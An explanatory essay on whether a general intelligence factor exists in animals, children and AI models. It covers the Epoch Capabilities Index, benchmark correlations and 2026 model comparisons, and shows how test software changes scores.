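Species averages don't show whether a chimpanzee that is good at one task is good at others. In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues returned to their results to look at differences between individuals, and found no general factor in either chimpanzees or children. Spatial abilities formed one group in both species. The chimpanzees' other abilities formed a second group, while the children's formed two more, one physical and one social. In 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues gave similar tests to 99 chimpanzees and did report a general factor, which was partly inherited.

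Evidence from other animals is also mixed. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five kinds of learning, including finding their way through water and telling odours apart. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. This is a moderate result, because the factor would account for at least 20 per cent even if the five tasks were unrelated. A 2020 review of 44 sets of animal data found an average correlation between tasks of just under 0.2, much weaker than is usual among people.

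Weak correlations may partly reflect poor tests, since an animal's score depends on its hunger and boldness as well as its ability. A score that changes greatly from day to day can't correlate strongly with anything. But hunger and boldness can also create a false general factor, because an animal that is calm and hungry throughout may do well on every task that offers food.

Species can also rank consistently across tasks even if the animals within each species don't. For example, two animals of one species might score (2, 3) and (3, 2) on two tasks, while two of another species score (8, 9) and (9, 8). Within each species, the animal that is better at the first task is worse at the second, but the second species scores far higher on both.

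Primate species may differ in general intelligence. In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues compiled published reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving companions. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, even after adjusting for how much attention each species had received. The researchers called this an across-species general intelligence. It is better evidence for a rough ranking of primates than the old ladder of nature provided, but reports of striking behaviour measure intelligence only indirectly, and counting tool use favours animals with hands.

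The correlation among primates may not extend to octopuses or bees, whose ancestors separated from those of primates more than 500 million years ago. It might reflect what primates have in common, just as the human general factor depends on who takes the tests. Researchers would also struggle to find a fair set of tasks for octopuses and bees.

### One index for AI systems

AI systems are easier to test than animals because they don't get hungry and will answer thousands of questions. The research organization Epoch AI combines their results on 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index applies item response theory to AI models and benchmarks instead of people and questions. A model's expected score on a benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

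1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point, as in Epoch AI's example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| Model's ECI | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
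| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for values that fit the known scores. Because many models are tested on several benchmarks, the method can compare two models that share no benchmarks. If an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new one only on a hard benchmark, the scores of a third model tested on both show how the benchmarks are related. Epoch AI then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

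The ECI formula assumes that all models can be ranked in a single order. Every slope is positive, so a model with a higher ECI should do better on every benchmark, and the calculation treats any exception as noise. The index therefore can't be evidence that one model does better than another on every benchmark.

It also can't establish that equal gaps are equal. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the same predictions follow from a different scale. If *A* is e raised to the power *C*, and *B* is e raised to the power *D*, the expected score becomes

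*A*^α ÷ (*A*^α + *B*^α)

This formula fits every score exactly as well as the first, but it turns equal differences in capability into equal ratios. Test results alone can't show which version measures capability in equal steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the same problem for claims about how fast AI is progressing.

### What remains after the first factor

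There is at least some support for ranking AI models in order. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between models' rankings on different benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two sets of mathematics problems, and 0.68 for those of different types. These correlations are higher than most between human tests, but the models may have been released years apart, which raises the correlations. Among people aged 3 to 15, vocabulary scores would correlate with shoe size because both increase with age. Similarly, rankings of models from 2019 to 2025 will correlate across benchmarks because recent models beat early ones at almost everything.

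Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models high on it were good at carrying out long tasks with software but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using results from similar models, which may make the models look more consistent than they are.

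The pattern was weaker in later models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most Claude models did better at software engineering than their overall ECI would suggest, but that the two latest models' mathematics scores were within a point of their overall ECI.

Other studies have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. It attributes the conflict partly to test sets that may not cover all the abilities that matter for AI.

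People don't fit on a single scale with AI models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) compared models with groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI but no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single index could reproduce both rankings, so the analysis measured four abilities. The best models ranked above every group of people in scientific knowledge but below the experts on abstract puzzles. The result is tentative, since only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, and in four of the analysis's ten runs the best models ranked below even the average adult on the puzzles.

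### A profile instead of a total

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes measuring AI systems on many scales. It provides 18 rubrics for judging what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. *Scales++* (2025) applies the method by having a language model rate each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. A simple logic puzzle written in dense legal prose might need only level 2 for reasoning but level 4 for verbal comprehension.

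A system's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success. A system with an ability of 3 on both scales would probably fail the legal puzzle, and its profile would show that the prose was the reason. The profile can also predict results on new questions, once somebody has rated them. A rubric gives a question the same level whoever attempts it, whereas an ECI depends on which other models took the tests, because their scores determine a benchmark's estimated difficulty.

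Despite these advantages, the scales do not give a single overall ranking, since two systems can each be ahead on some of them. The rubrics also reflect human ideas of what abilities exist, so they would miss a skill with no human counterpart, and the language model that does the rating can make mistakes.

### Two models that each lead

Two leading models from 2026 are incomparable in this way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of unfamiliar games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's model. Opus 5 ran at a lower effort setting, at which Astra scored 54.8 per cent.

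With tools, Opus 5 scored 63.6 per cent to Astra's 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many academic fields. These figures come from OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate a competitor's lead.

A model's score, and therefore its rank, can depend as much on how the tester runs it as on which model it is. Astra's 62.7 per cent came from ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. With software that also preserved its earlier reasoning, Astra scored 98.6 per cent at the same effort. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier dispute over testing software, in which another OpenAI model scored 7.8 per cent on the official software but, according to OpenAI, overtook Opus 5 on OpenAI's own.

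Newer versions have since appeared, but a high rank on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) still doesn't guarantee success on other tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that topped the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Other kinds of mind

Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why models' scores rise together. In a "deep" world, unrelated tasks depend on one underlying ability, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the pattern in Claude's scores as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work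 on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The contingent explanation gives no reason to expect a general factor in minds that were not trained to serve the same customers. Even the deep explanation might apply only to systems that learn in similar ways. Most models in the index are language models with similar designs and much of their training text in common. The program AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else.

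Including such specialists can turn a positive correlation negative. If three models score 20, 40 and 60 on a general knowledge test and the same on a test of Go, the correlation is a perfect 1. Add a fourth that scores 0 on general knowledge and 100 on Go, and the correlation falls to −0.38. Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialized model may get a low ECI despite being capable in its own field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn, in discussing IQ tests, that correlations found among people may not hold for other minds. The same warning applies to correlations found among language models.

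One way to test how far the general factor extends is to give models tasks unlike any they were trained on and see whether the usual leaders still score highest. Epoch AI suggests this test but points out that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unfamiliar. Animal researchers can at least raise an animal themselves and know what it has done before.
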